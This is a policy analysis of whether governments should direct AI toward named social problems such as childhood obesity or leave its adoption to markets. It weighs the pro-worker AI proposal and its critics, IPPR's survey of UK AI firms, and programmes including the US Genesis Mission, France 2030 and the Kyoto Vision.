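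The polls are good evidence that people are worried, but much weaker evidence of what would reassure them. Asking people about the greatest risks to humanity can't show whether they would worry less if AI were helping to reduce childhood obesity. Pew's 16 percent is also less bleak than it sounds, because many of the other respondents are as excited as they are concerned. Powell and Jung themselves cite a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which nearly nine in ten people in the UK supported independent regulation of AI, a demand for safety policy. Using AI to read X-rays gives people who fear that it will escape human control little reason to fear it less.

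Data centres also face opposition, which Powell and Jung list among the early signs that AI is becoming a political issue. They cite a guide from the group AlgorithmWatch on how local communities in Europe can resist data centres. People who live near a planned site commonly object to its effect on electricity bills, water supplies and air quality.

These objections would apply equally to a data centre used only to search for new antibiotics. They look like plain opposition, mainly to local effects, and someone who uses AI every day could share them. Powell and Jung don't show that a clearer public purpose would win these opponents over. A town could test this by asking residents about the same building with and without a promise of free computing for local hospitals. A promise of lower electricity bills might well persuade more of them than the free computing would.

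So far the British government has responded to public worry mostly with reassurance about jobs. Its *AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans*, a set of independent plans for sectors such as clean energy and life sciences, are supposed to speed up adoption "with a pro-worker approach". In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* promised benefits "in every postcode" and £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape jobs. This reassurance addresses a real fear, but it leaves open what AI should be used for.

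### The case for letting AI spread without a plan

The best defence of adoption policy is that nobody knows in advance what a general-purpose technology will be most useful for. The economic historian Paul David gave the classic example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century. Their share did not reach half until around 1920.

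A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners had to place the machines close to the shafts, often on several floors. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then build light, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. Productivity in American manufacturing grew much faster in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of these motors.

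Owners and engineers discovered the advantages of single-storey factories by trying things out; no ministry had asked for such buildings. A government that set missions for electricity in 1890 would probably have asked for better street lighting. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to steer AI toward problems that people can already name. It also explains why a government might reasonably spend on skills and computing power that anyone can use.

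Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, takes a similar view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on work with Sayash Kapoor. He separates invention, which produces better models, from innovation, which turns them into products, and diffusion, in which people take up those products and adapt to them. He stresses that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. In the essay behind the talk, which has the same title, he and Kapoor hold that where mistakes are dangerous, diffusion lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and rules change slowly.

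Jung worried that people rebuilt cities around the car before anyone had thought it through. If AI spreads over decades, people will have more time to notice bad uses and correct them, which weakens the case for setting goals early.

But the NHS already uses AI on a third of its chest X-rays, so decades may be too long an estimate even for medicine. Those X-rays are also a poor example of unplanned diffusion, because the government had chosen a problem and paid for AI to help with it. Its AI Diagnostic Fund allocated £21 million to twelve imaging networks, covering 66 hospital trusts, partly to diagnose and treat lung cancer faster.

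David's history is also evidence against the way governments measure adoption. A factory that swapped its steam engine for an electric motor but kept the old shafts would have counted as electrified years before its owner gained much from electricity. It would have counted towards a target of 90 percent as much as a factory that had been completely rebuilt. The history supports cheap access, training and freedom to reorganise work, all of which a government can provide without a target for the number of users.

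A government can also fund work on a few named problems. Paying for tools against childhood obesity doesn't stop a furniture maker from experimenting with AI, unless the two compete for scarce engineers or computing power. The diffusion argument is therefore much stronger against holding back other uses than against naming and funding priorities.

Unplanned experimentation works best at finding uses that make money for the person who finds them. The factory owners who found a better layout kept the extra profit, so they had good reason to keep looking. Many public services lack this incentive. When a school helps a child avoid diabetes, for example, the savings go to the health service and the family, years later.

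## Would markets send AI to the most important problems anyway?

Economists would describe the school's position as a gap between private and social returns. The private return on an invention is what its maker earns from it, and the social return is what everyone gains, including people who never pay for it. Companies mostly decide what to build based on the private return. If the projects with the highest private returns also have the highest social returns, a government has little reason to interfere.

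### A firm with two projects

Suppose an AI company has enough engineers for one new product. It could build a tool that helps hospitals diagnose heart disease, or one that helps schools and families prevent childhood obesity. The figures below are invented.

| | Diagnostic tool | Prevention tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | £10 million | £10 million |
| Payments from buyers | £30 million | £12 million |
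| Company's profit | £20 million | £2 million |
| Benefit to everyone, including buyers | £40 million | £100 million |
| Benefit minus cost of development | £30 million | £90 million |

Buyers pay more for the diagnostic tool because it helps patients already in the hospital, which has a budget for treating them. The prevention tool would mostly benefit people who don't buy it, as when a school prevents diabetes in its students. Nobody can tell which children would have fallen ill without the tool, so the company can't bill anyone for the illness it prevented.

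The company picks the diagnostic tool, although society would gain £60 million more from the prevention tool. A subsidy of just over £18 million for the prevention tool would change the company's choice. Most of the subsidy is not a loss to society, because it moves money from taxpayers to the company. But taxes discourage some useful work and spending. If each pound of tax causes 20p of such losses, the subsidy costs society £3.6 million, and society still gains about £56 million from the switch.

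Officials don't need exact figures to decide whether to switch. Switching is worthwhile if the prevention tool's true benefit is more than £43.6 million, so they could overestimate the benefit by a factor of two and still do some good. Switching would also be worthwhile if the tool had an even chance of failing completely, though the company would then need £24 million and the gain to society would shrink to about £5 million. If officials overestimated the benefit that much and the tool also had an even chance of failing, society would lose nearly £20 million by switching.

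The case for steering depends on companies capturing a larger fraction of the benefit from some projects than from others. In the example, the company captures 75 percent of the benefit of diagnosis and 12 percent of the benefit of prevention. Most inventors earn less than their inventions are worth, partly because other people copy them, but that alone doesn't justify steering. If every company captured the same fraction of the benefit, companies would build too little of everything but would still choose roughly the right projects, and a general tax break for research would be enough.

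Companies can also earn more from a product than it is worth to society. If two clothing shops both buy AI-written advertisements, each may mostly take customers from the other.

Jung believes incentives in health systems won't guide investment toward prevention. Almost 7 million people in the UK live with major illnesses, many of which are preventable. But the NHS is by far the largest buyer of health care in Britain, so a shortage of prevention tools partly reflects public spending decisions, not just the market. Ministers who want to address the shortage could start by reviewing what the NHS buys.

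### Choices that are hard to undo

Even if companies choose well today, their choices can limit later options. Under path dependence, an early choice makes it easier to continue in the same direction than to change, even after people regret that choice.

Jung's example is the American city rebuilt around the car. By 1923, traffic in some cities was so bad that people talked of barring cars from downtown streets. Planners mostly made room for more cars instead. Jung cites the historian Lewis Mumford, who complained that the new cities put everyday destinations beyond walking distance and reduced access to public spaces. Once homes and shops had spread out along the highways, families without cars had trouble getting around, so more families bought cars and wanted more roads. Jung also cites the historian Peter Hall, who says planners didn't notice until the 1960s how deprived the inner-city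 poor still were.

Mumford believed that better early planning would have brought a lasting rise in living standards. That may be true, but the example is a poor argument against markets, because public authorities built the highways. Governments can lock in mistakes as firmly as companies can, and an AI mission could also lock one in. Jung's best answer would be that governments will shape AI in any case, through what they build and buy, so they should decide what they want from it.

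Most AI is also easier to replace than a highway. A hospital can cancel a software contract within a year or two. Recovering would take much longer if the hospital had stopped training people to read scans, or had spent a decade collecting only the data its diagnostic software needed. Path dependence in AI therefore probably comes mainly from the skills, records and buildings that people organise around the software.

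### The case for pro-worker AI

The most detailed recent argument that markets take AI in the wrong direction is about jobs. Daron Acemoglu has argued for some thirty years that people choose the direction of technology, and that prices, regulations and the balance of power between employers and workers affect their choice. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) apply this idea to AI. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes people's skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what they can do. Making AI pro-worker is a goal for how AI affects work, and a government could pursue it alongside a goal such as better health.

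Expertise earns a high wage only if it is both useful and scarce. American air traffic controllers typically earn about $145,000 a year, and school crossing guards about $40,000. Both jobs protect lives, but almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days.

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types:

| Type | What it does | Example | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
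| Labour-augmenting | Makes workers better at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | It depends |
| Capital-augmenting | Makes existing machines better or cheaper | A lighter, faster cable stripper | It depends |
| Automation | Gives workers' tasks to machines | A robot that installs cables | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Lets less trained workers do tasks that used to need experts | A finger clip that measures blood oxygen without a laboratory | It depends |
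| New task-creating | Creates work that requires new expertise | Fibre-optic networks, which electricians had to learn to install | Yes |

A faster tool doesn't always help the person using it. If electricians can install cables twice as fast, the price of installation may fall by more than half, and they could end up earning less.

The paper illustrates the differences with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, a job that 161,000 Americans held in 2024 at a median wage of $79,000.

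- **The Aviation Maintenance Automator** uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to tell an untrained person what to do. Airlines no longer need certified mechanics, so they stop paying for their expertise.
- **The AMT Assistant** supports a trained mechanic, who sends it photographs and diagnostic data. It suggests tests and repairs and fills in the paperwork. Mechanics can take on harder problems, but beginners catch up with experienced colleagues sooner and compete with them for work.
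- **AMT Liftoff** teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does that job yet, so the newcomers don't undercut anybody.

New tasks were the main reason automation did not leave most people without well-paid work in the past. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that didn't exist in 1940. But the balance between automation and new tasks has worsened. Labour's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74 percent in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016. Much of the new work since 1980 has been professional, technical or managerial, so it seldom helped the factory and office workers who had lost their jobs.

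Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why profit-seeking companies might not want pro-worker tools, even if the tools make staff more productive. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because their employer depends on what they know. Managers can gain by making these workers replaceable, even if the company then produces less. Suppose a company brings in £100 million, of which workers receive £60 million and shareholders £40 million. Shareholders would be better off with an automated process that brought in only £90 million but left them £50 million. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo have found evidence that companies aim automation at tasks where workers earn this kind of premium. Managers in conflict with a union have a similar motive.

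AI developers build what these managers want to buy. The largest developers are now skilled at making and selling automation software, and start-ups follow them because they hope to sell to the large companies or be bought by them. Acemoglu and colleagues also see an ideological cause. Many AI researchers regard artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that exceeds all human abilities, as their field's highest goal, and AGI would replace workers across the economy.

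Automation also resembles pollution, because the company gets the savings while the town where it cuts jobs bears much of the harm. When many people in one place lose their jobs, more of them die early, separate from their families or become addicted to drugs.

The paper ends with nine policy directions. Governments could pay for AI that supports staff in health and education, hire their own AI experts, fund research on how people and AI work together, and run prize competitions. They could tax hiring no more heavily than software, enforce competition law, and give workers a say in how employers use AI. They could also stop companies from freely training AI on people's expertise, and loosen licensing rules, such as those that keep nurses from doing some of a doctor's tasks. Health and education are promising places to start because the American government already pays for much of both. Public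 insurance covered 43 percent of the country's $4.9 trillion in health spending in 2023.

Acemoglu and colleagues accept that there are no authoritative estimates of how far companies neglect pro-worker AI, and they rely on anecdotes and their own reading of the industry. One of their examples suggests that markets sometimes do produce it. Food couriers in China often have to phone customers to get into a building, which put couriers with hearing impairments at a disadvantage. In 2024 one delivery platform added a chatbot that turns these couriers' text into speech and the customer's speech into text. They had been getting worse customer reviews than other couriers, and after that the gap closed. The platform's own developers noticed the problem and fixed it, presumably because the platform gains when deliveries go well.

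Acemoglu and colleagues' optimism about working alongside AI also depends on AI staying unreliable. They argue that a tool must be nearly flawless to replace an expert but only helpful to assist one, and they doubt that AGI is close. In April 2026, Powell and Jung cited an estimate that one model could complete software tasks that take a skilled engineer nearly 12 hours, with a 50 percent success rate. That is far from flawless, but models have improved since, and a company may automate a job that AI only assisted a year earlier. A government that subsidised the AMT Assistant might therefore also be funding the first version of the Automator.

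### What British AI firms sell

IPPR has better data on the neglect of prevention. *The direction of AI innovation in the UK* (Jung and Srinivasa Desikan, 2025) classified 3,256 AI firms by what they offer. About 85 percent offered general improvements, such as better data analysis or customer service. The other 15 percent offered a specific solution to a problem in one sector, such as detecting damp in homes.

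They then looked more closely at 200 firms that specialise in health. Of these, 48 worked on diagnosis, 32 on developing drugs, 24 on improving treatment and 24, or 12 percent, on prevention. None tried to connect schools, employers and local services to improve the health of a whole community, an approach that IPPR considers important. In transport, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan judged that only 9 percent of 211 firms clearly served the government's aim of an affordable, low-carbon system. Driverless vehicles were the largest category.

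IPPR calls such areas deployment gaps, meaning that AI could bring large social benefits there but few people are developing or using it.

The researchers built the database largely with AI. They began with a list of British AI organisations from UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, and added 63 firms missing from it. They used Perplexity's search tool to gather information about each firm from the web, then used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to classify whether the firm solved a general or a specific problem and whether it served one sector or many. To find the more detailed categories, they used a language model to summarise each business in one sentence, grouped the sentences with clustering software, and made some adjustments by hand.

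Jung and Srinivasa Desikan checked the results for 50 firms, under 2 percent of the total. The AI had used the same sources a human researcher would find, and its summaries were accurate. But an accurate summary can still end up in the wrong category. They describe their findings as "indicative and experimental, rather than conclusive". The number of firms they report also varies. In their appendix, they write that the analysis covers the 3,150 that were still in business.

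The results depend considerably on how the categories are drawn. One firm counted under diagnosis makes software that looks for breast cancer in mammograms, though many doctors would call screening a kind of prevention. If the 18 firms that monitor patients' health remotely also counted as prevention, prevention's share would rise from 12 to 21 percent. In transport, tools that save fuel count as "operational efficiency", so they fall outside the 9 percent even though they cut emissions.

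A count of firms also doesn't measure investment or impact. A two-person start-up with a diet app counts as much as Google Health, which is in the database. The 24 prevention firms might have more money than the 48 diagnostic firms, or almost none. The database also leaves out established businesses that use AI internally and firms with no British office. A parent who asks a general chatbot to plan cheap, healthy meals is arguably using AI for prevention, but that use wouldn't appear in the data.

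It is also unclear what share prevention should have. To show that 12 percent is too low, researchers would have to compare what the next £1 million would achieve in prevention and in diagnosis. The low number might reflect poor incentives, as in the example of the company with two projects. It might also mean that AI can't do much about childhood obesity, since a better app won't change what the shop next to a school sells. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan mention EatingAI, a company whose software recommends foods and counts calories, but they attribute much of the problem to unhealthy food that is cheap, tempting and heavily advertised.

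Markets alone didn't produce this pattern. About a quarter of the firms that focused on one sector had received some public money, compared with 8 percent of those with a very broad focus. General products still dominate, even though specialists are already more likely to get public funding.

Other evidence on health is consistent with IPPR's but adds little. HospiMedica's *AI Framework Aims to Turn Medical Care from Reactive to Preventive* (2026), a trade press report on research at Imperial College London, also describes medical AI as concentrated in diagnosis and decision support, and prevention as underused.

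The British government's *AI Adoption Research* (DSIT, updated February 2026) surveyed 3,500 businesses with at least five employees by telephone between February and May 2025. Only 16 percent used AI, and 85 percent of those used it to work with or generate text. Among businesses that used AI or planned to, the most common applications were marketing and administration (72 percent each) and IT (64 percent), and 65 percent gave efficiency or productivity as a reason. Three quarters of users said AI had made their workforce more productive, but 77 percent had seen no change in revenue.

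These answers from buyers fit IPPR's finding, from its study of sellers, that most firms sell general improvements. Powell and Jung base their complaint about easy uses of AI on this research. Their reading is reasonable for business, but DSIT left health, education and public administration out of its sample, so the survey can't show whether those sectors neglect prevention or any other public goal. The fieldwork is also from early 2025, when only 7 percent of the businesses using AI had adopted agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

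Powell and Jung accept that markets will eventually fill some of the gaps. They expect the worst delays in public services and in parts of the private sector where public benefit is high but profit is low. This claim is narrower than saying companies generally build the wrong things, and it fits the evidence better.

### Is "pro-worker" a usable target?

The economist Joshua Gans published a sharp critique of the proposal for pro-worker AI within weeks of its appearance. He shares the aim of spreading income more equally and would welcome technology that raises labour's share, but he doesn't think anyone knows what pro-worker AI is.

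His main objection is that the definition combines two conflicting goals for AI, expanding what workers can do and making their expertise more valuable. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people an ability makes that ability less scarce.

Gans illustrates this with education. Schools give skills to people who lack them, as an expertise-levelling technology does. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well. Universal schooling ended their advantage, yet nobody concludes that it was bad for workers. Under the five types, however, its effect on workers would be ambiguous.

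The definition can still hold despite this objection, because wages depend on demand as well as scarcity. If a tool trains 10,000 mechanics to repair spacecraft while the space industry needs 20,000, the mechanics gain both new abilities and higher pay. This is why Acemoglu and colleagues favour technologies that create new tasks. They say that newcomers often gain from expertise-levelling while established experts may lose, which was true of literacy too, and they don't describe it as bad.

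Gans's example still seriously weakens the case for using "pro-worker" as a guide for policy. Universal schooling was among the best things governments have done for workers, and a subsidy reserved for unambiguously pro-worker technology would have excluded it. Acemoglu and colleagues seem to recognise that this rule would be too strict, since their proposal to loosen licensing would encourage this kind of competition between nurses and doctors.

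Gans also doubts that officials could recognise a pro-worker tool in advance. An AI assistant that tells teachers what each pupil is struggling with, one of the paper's examples, might make good teachers more effective or let less qualified people do their job. Empowerment Companion, also in the paper, is an even harder case. It guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results, and Acemoglu and colleagues consider it potentially pro-worker. They consider Amazon Flex, an app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers, to be the opposite. They guess that the two use similar technology and differ in what the employer intends. A grant to a software developer can't control how employers use a tool, although rules on monitoring at work might.

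Gans's third complaint is that the paper doesn't identify a clear market failure. Economists concluded that fossil fuels were a problem because nobody paid for the pollution. He asks what the equivalent is for AI, and considers the nine policies a "laundry list" of things its authors would like anyway.

The reply is stronger here. The American tax code taxes a company more for hiring a worker than for buying software that does the same job. The obvious remedy for this distortion is to tax the two equally. The harm from mass layoffs is also a market failure, as is automation aimed at well-paid workers. But Gans is right that several items on the list, such as hiring AI experts into government, don't correct any particular failure. The paper also doesn't estimate the size of any of these distortions for AI, so a government could not work out how large a subsidy should be.

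Gans had already disagreed with Acemoglu and Johnson in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, a review of their book *Power and Progress*. He disputed their view that companies would rush into automation that barely raises productivity. He argued that companies find it hard to reorganise around AI, so they do it only when the gain is large. He gave the example of programmers, whose productivity had risen by as much as 50 percent with AI tools. He thought the book gave compelling evidence that technology's direction is a choice, and he worried about how few people make that choice. But he was much less convinced that companies are choosing the wrong direction for AI.

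*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes up Gans's argument and adds cases in which people misjudged a technology's effect on jobs. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets led to new careers in financial analysis, and satellite navigation helped create ride-hailing and delivery apps. The post also raises the knowledge problem, the objection that planners lack the dispersed information they would need to choose well. It predicts that AI will raise productivity and that wages will follow "eventually".

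Workers can suffer a great deal of hardship before wages rise. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that British weavers' earnings fell by two thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century. Wages in Britain did eventually rise, but a weaver who was 30 when his trade collapsed may not have lived to benefit.

### Redistribution instead of steering

Noah Smith, an economics writer, would let technology develop without steering it and protect people from the consequences. In *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers* (2023), a post in his newsletter Noahpinion, he argues that nobody can predict which technologies will help workers and which will replace them.

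In one thought experiment, readers imagine living in 1870 and somehow knowing which inventions will spread over the next fifty years, including electricity, cars, telephones and mass production. They have to sort these into ones that will raise wages and ones that will destroy jobs. They could guess that cars would ruin people who looked after horses, but they couldn't know how many jobs car factories would create or what those jobs would pay. An economic model wouldn't help, because its results depend on numbers that can't be estimated from past technologies. By 1970, nearly everyone who wanted work still had it, and wages were far higher.

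Smith's modern example is the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2022 there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists. If someone with Hinton's knowledge of AI could be so wrong about one profession, Smith sees no reason to trust a panel of experts with the whole economy. He thinks such a panel would reward and punish almost at random, which would hold back innovation without protecting anyone.

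He would rather strengthen institutions that work whatever happens. Governments could give workers more power within companies, as in Germany, where unions have seats on company boards and tend to support automation. They could set up simple, nearly universal cash benefits before a crisis, because expanding an existing programme is much easier than creating a new one. They could also make the tax on profits rise automatically if workers' share of national income falls too low, and use the money for those benefits.

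Acemoglu and colleagues agree that it is hard to target helpful technologies in the abstract, so they would begin with health care and education, where they already see plenty of opportunities. This makes prediction easier, but an official who buys an AI tool for nurses still has to guess whether hospitals will use it to improve care or to employ fewer nurses. The official could at least include a staffing condition in a hospital's contract, which isn't possible for the labour market as a whole.

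Powell and Jung question whether cash is a good substitute for work. They cite evidence that people would rather have policies that keep them employed than policies that replace their income, and they worry that people without jobs would lose their influence over the economy. A worker can threaten to strike, but someone living on a government benefit depends on the next government's willingness to pay it. Smith's plan for stronger unions partly addresses this concern. It would also affect the direction of technology, since a union with seats on the board can object to one AI system and ask for another.

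Smith's objection is much weaker against a goal such as reducing childhood obesity. It is better for a child not to get diabetes whatever the labour market looks like in 2070, and officials can measure whether a programme works. They may still back the wrong tool, but they can stop paying for it if children's health doesn't improve.

Redistribution also does little to change the choice made by the company with two projects. If the government taxed its £20 million profit from the diagnostic tool and gave the money to families, some of them might spend a little more on prevention. Most of the benefit of preventing illness would still go to people who don't pay for it, so the company would keep choosing the diagnostic tool.

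## Which problems have governments already asked AI to solve?

Some governments have named problems for AI to work on and committed public money to them. The most detailed programme is the American Genesis Mission, which President Trump set up in November 2025. Britain and France also have programmes. In October 2026, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a joint statement on science called the Kyoto Vision.

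### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission applies AI to scientific research. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), Trump's executive order, compares the project to the Manhattan Project and puts the Energy Department in charge. The department runs the national laboratories, several of the world's fastest supercomputers and the American nuclear weapons complex. It is building a shared platform where researchers can use government computers, datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories.

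The order also set out how officials would choose the problems. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 challenges, in fields that had to include manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and microchips. The president's science adviser then had 30 days to review the list and work with other agencies on a longer one. The same officials update the list every year. No step involves the public. Outside organisations can contribute data, computing power or expertise as partners.

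The first list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, appeared in February 2026 and had 26 entries. Few contain a number that anyone could check later. The goal for nuclear power is to deliver reactors at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. For the electricity grid, it is to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve cost and reliability by at least 10 percent. Neither goal has a date or a baseline, so neither would pass Mazzucato's test for a mission. A drug discovery challenge that officials added in July comes closer. Its goal is to halve, within ten years, the time it takes to bring a new drug to patients, which can now be more than a decade.

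The mission as a whole also aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, a target that was not in the executive order. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) refers to doubling "R&D output" but gives no unit. If the unit were published papers, AI could probably double it without leading to any new cures, because AI makes papers easier to write.

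### The money and the first year

The $5 billion in that title consists of grants, datasets and research facilities committed by more than 15 federal agencies. Some of it may be money the agencies already had. LawAI, a legal research group, points out that an executive order cannot create new funding, so the mission's later steps depend on Congress. In March, *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) opened the main call for proposals so far, which was much smaller than $5 billion. Industry has pledged another $2.5 billion in forms such as computing power and access to AI models.

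Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft in November allowed about $468 million for work related to Genesis. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, accepts that money limits what it can do. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, he disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. The suspicion is understandable because the department is operating on last year's budget while its list of priorities grows.

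The March call drew more than 5,000 submissions. In July, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) named 278 winners. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to deliver nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. Selection did not guarantee payment, since the department could still cancel during negotiations. More awards in October brought the total to 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the department's new name for AI.)

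For the mission's first anniversary, the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists as its main milestones the 297 projects, the $2.5 billion from partners and a new supercomputer called Lux. These are inputs, like the million AI courses in Britain's progress report. The supercomputer would count as a milestone whether or not it helped to find a new cancer drug, though it is too early to expect one four months after the department chose the first projects. The executive order does require a better measure, an annual report from the energy secretary to the president on research outcomes, including scientific advances and prototypes.

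### Who writes the list

In February, when the Energy Department wrote the list, none of the 26 challenges was mainly about illness. Eight concerned nuclear weapons, nuclear emergencies or the spread of nuclear materials. Five months later, more than 15 agencies contributed to a new version, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, which has 33 challenges. Four of them are about health:

- finding the causes of chronic disease, which affects more than 40 percent of American children;
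- discovering drugs faster, including new uses for existing ones;
- treating childhood cancer;
- predicting which veterans are at risk of illness, suicide or homelessness.

The list changed between July and February because the health and veterans' departments now had a part in it. American children's health had not improved in that time. Each entry includes a "justification", which usually explains that the agencies involved have the laboratories, data or computers needed for the work. It seldom explains why the problem matters more than those left out. This is a sensible way to avoid projects doomed to fail, but it favours problems that already have a well-equipped agency behind them. The White House describes no role for the departments of housing, education or labour.

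Housing appears as a hoped-for benefit of cheaper construction. The February entry on buildings attributed high costs partly to fragmented permitting and proposed using AI to speed up permits. In July officials widened the entry to include roads, ports and runways. The new version still lists more affordable housing as a benefit, but it mostly proposes using AI for new materials, simulated tests and predictive maintenance. Stronger concrete would do little to make housing affordable in a city that allows hardly any new flats.

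The rest of the July list consists of five challenges on industry, seven on infrastructure and energy, eight on scientific discovery and nine on security. Social goals are a clear minority. They would make up only nine of the 33 even on a generous count that added the entry that mentions housing, the two that promise cheaper electricity, the clean-up of nuclear waste and the early detection of biological threats.

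The American government spends far more on health and housing through other programmes, so this doesn't prove that it neglects social problems. Scientific and social goals also don't always conflict. The Protein Data Bank, which made AlphaFold possible, would have looked like pure science on a list like this. But a discovery in physics may take decades to help anyone, and it may never help the people whose problems prompted politicians to talk about AI for the public good.

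### Britain, France and the Kyoto Vision

Britain has separate AI programmes for science and public services. In November 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its AI for Science Strategy, which came with up to £137 million and made drug discovery its first mission. Drug discovery is scientific work, though patients could gain a great deal from it.

The AI Exemplars are closer to everyday life. They are trials of AI in public services that ministers and departments chose as showcases. One drafts hospital discharge paperwork, and another transcribes probation officers' meetings. Officials can measure how much time such a tool saves within months by timing the task with and without it, and the result matters to a patient waiting to go home. But faster paperwork doesn't reduce how many people fall ill. Powell and Jung welcome projects of this kind but complain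 that governments treat them more as case studies than as part of an overall strategy.

France set its goals first and treated AI as one of several ways to reach them. President Emmanuel Macron launched France 2030, a €54 billion investment plan, in October 2021. Some of its ten objectives have measurable targets, such as producing at least 20 biological medicines and nearly two million electric and hybrid cars a year by 2030. The government says it designed the plan in consultation with businesses, researchers and local authorities. That is a wider group than the one that chose the Genesis challenges, but it still leaves out most citizens.

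The parts of France 2030 devoted to AI look more like adoption policy. They include about €360 million for nine university centres for AI research and teaching. In 2024 Macron also set a goal of training 100,000 people a year in AI, up from 40,000. France has checkable targets for medicines and cars, but its best-known AI target is for the number of people trained, and those graduates could work on new medicines or on advertising.

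The Kyoto Vision is mostly about how countries should do research, not which problems they should solve. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, launched it at a forum in Japan. Daws (2026), in *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research*, lists data access, computing and research integrity among the Vision's subjects. Curry (2026), in *Don’t be dazzled by fools’ gold*, calls the one-page text sensible if rather innocuous. The text supports new ways of funding research, careful use of AI in scientific work and training for young scientists. It commits the signatories to nothing specific and has no budget or deadline, so nobody will be able to tell whether it has succeeded.

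*Ber Norge vise mot og avvise omstridt Trump-initiativ* (Rønning, 2026) reports that the statement worried leading German research organisations after Germany signed it. They fear that governments will move money away from universities, increase political control and weaken scientists' freedom. The president of the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters urged Norway to reject the statement, and by 22 October the Norwegian government had not decided. The statement is a page long and contains no commitments, so it could do little of this damage by itself. The critics are probably reacting to its sponsor and to a much longer Trump administration paper, which Curry notes the statement draws heavily on.

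| Programme | Who chose the problems | Social problems it covers | Money and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | The US Energy Department, later with other agencies | Chronic disease, childhood cancer, veterans' health, housing costs | More than $5 billion in commitments; double scientific productivity within a decade |
| AI for Science Strategy | Britain's science department | New treatments for disease | Up to £137 million |
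| AI Exemplars | British ministers and departments | Delays and paperwork in public services | Small trials |
| France 2030 | The French president and government | Health, food and clean transport, with AI as one tool | €54 billion for the whole plan; main targets for 2030 |
| Kyoto Vision | No specific problems chosen | None in particular | No commitments |

Governments have directed large AI budgets and national ambitions mainly at science and industry. Their use of AI for social problems has mostly been in medical research and trials in public services. Officials and politicians chose these priorities, and voters had an indirect say through the people they elected. The US Congress used its control of the budget to limit Genesis, but that vote was about how much to spend and didn't show whether Americans would rather direct AI at fusion power or at the cost of childcare.

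### Treating social problems as technical ones

In 2022, Inga Ulnicane, a technology policy researcher at De Montfort University in Britain, examined AI policy documents from governments, international organisations and think tanks. She found that they typically presented AI as a technical fix for society's problems. Many of these are what researchers call wicked problems, which are complex and uncertain and have no straightforward solution.

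Ulnicane also found that the documents set out two purposes, economic competitiveness and help with social challenges, without examining whether they conflict. One document warned that European industry "cannot miss the train". Ulnicane asks why it can't take another train, and where it wants to go. In her view, putting growth first is as much a choice of values as putting the climate first, although governments often present the priority on growth as neutral.

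The Genesis list fits this description well. Every entry has a heading for the "AI Solution", so an official who concluded that a problem mainly needed money or a new law would have nowhere to write it. The two purposes also conflict. One challenge is to build data centres faster to win the AI race, while another is to keep electricity affordable and reliable despite the demand from data centres, which the nuclear entry also cites. Building fewer data centres would also ease the pressure on the grid, but the list doesn't include that option.

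The objection is strongest where people already know a lot about what would help. The entry on chronic disease says the causes of rising obesity and diabetes are poorly understood, and proposes linking data on genes, chemicals and health. Its reasoning is that "Knowing the causes of disease is the precondition for preventing it." That is often true, but the British navy prevented scurvy with lemon juice more than a century before anyone identified vitamin C. Governments also know that cheap, heavily advertised junk food contributes to childhood obesity. A minister who doesn't want to confront food companies could fund the research and put off the decision until the results come in.

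The objection looks too broad when applied to other entries. Roughly 15,000 American children get cancer each year, but they have hundreds of different diseases, so a single hospital may see only a handful of cases of each. With so few patients, doctors struggle to learn which treatments work. Combining records from many hospitals and looking for patterns in them is a technical task that suits AI well and that political courage can't accomplish.

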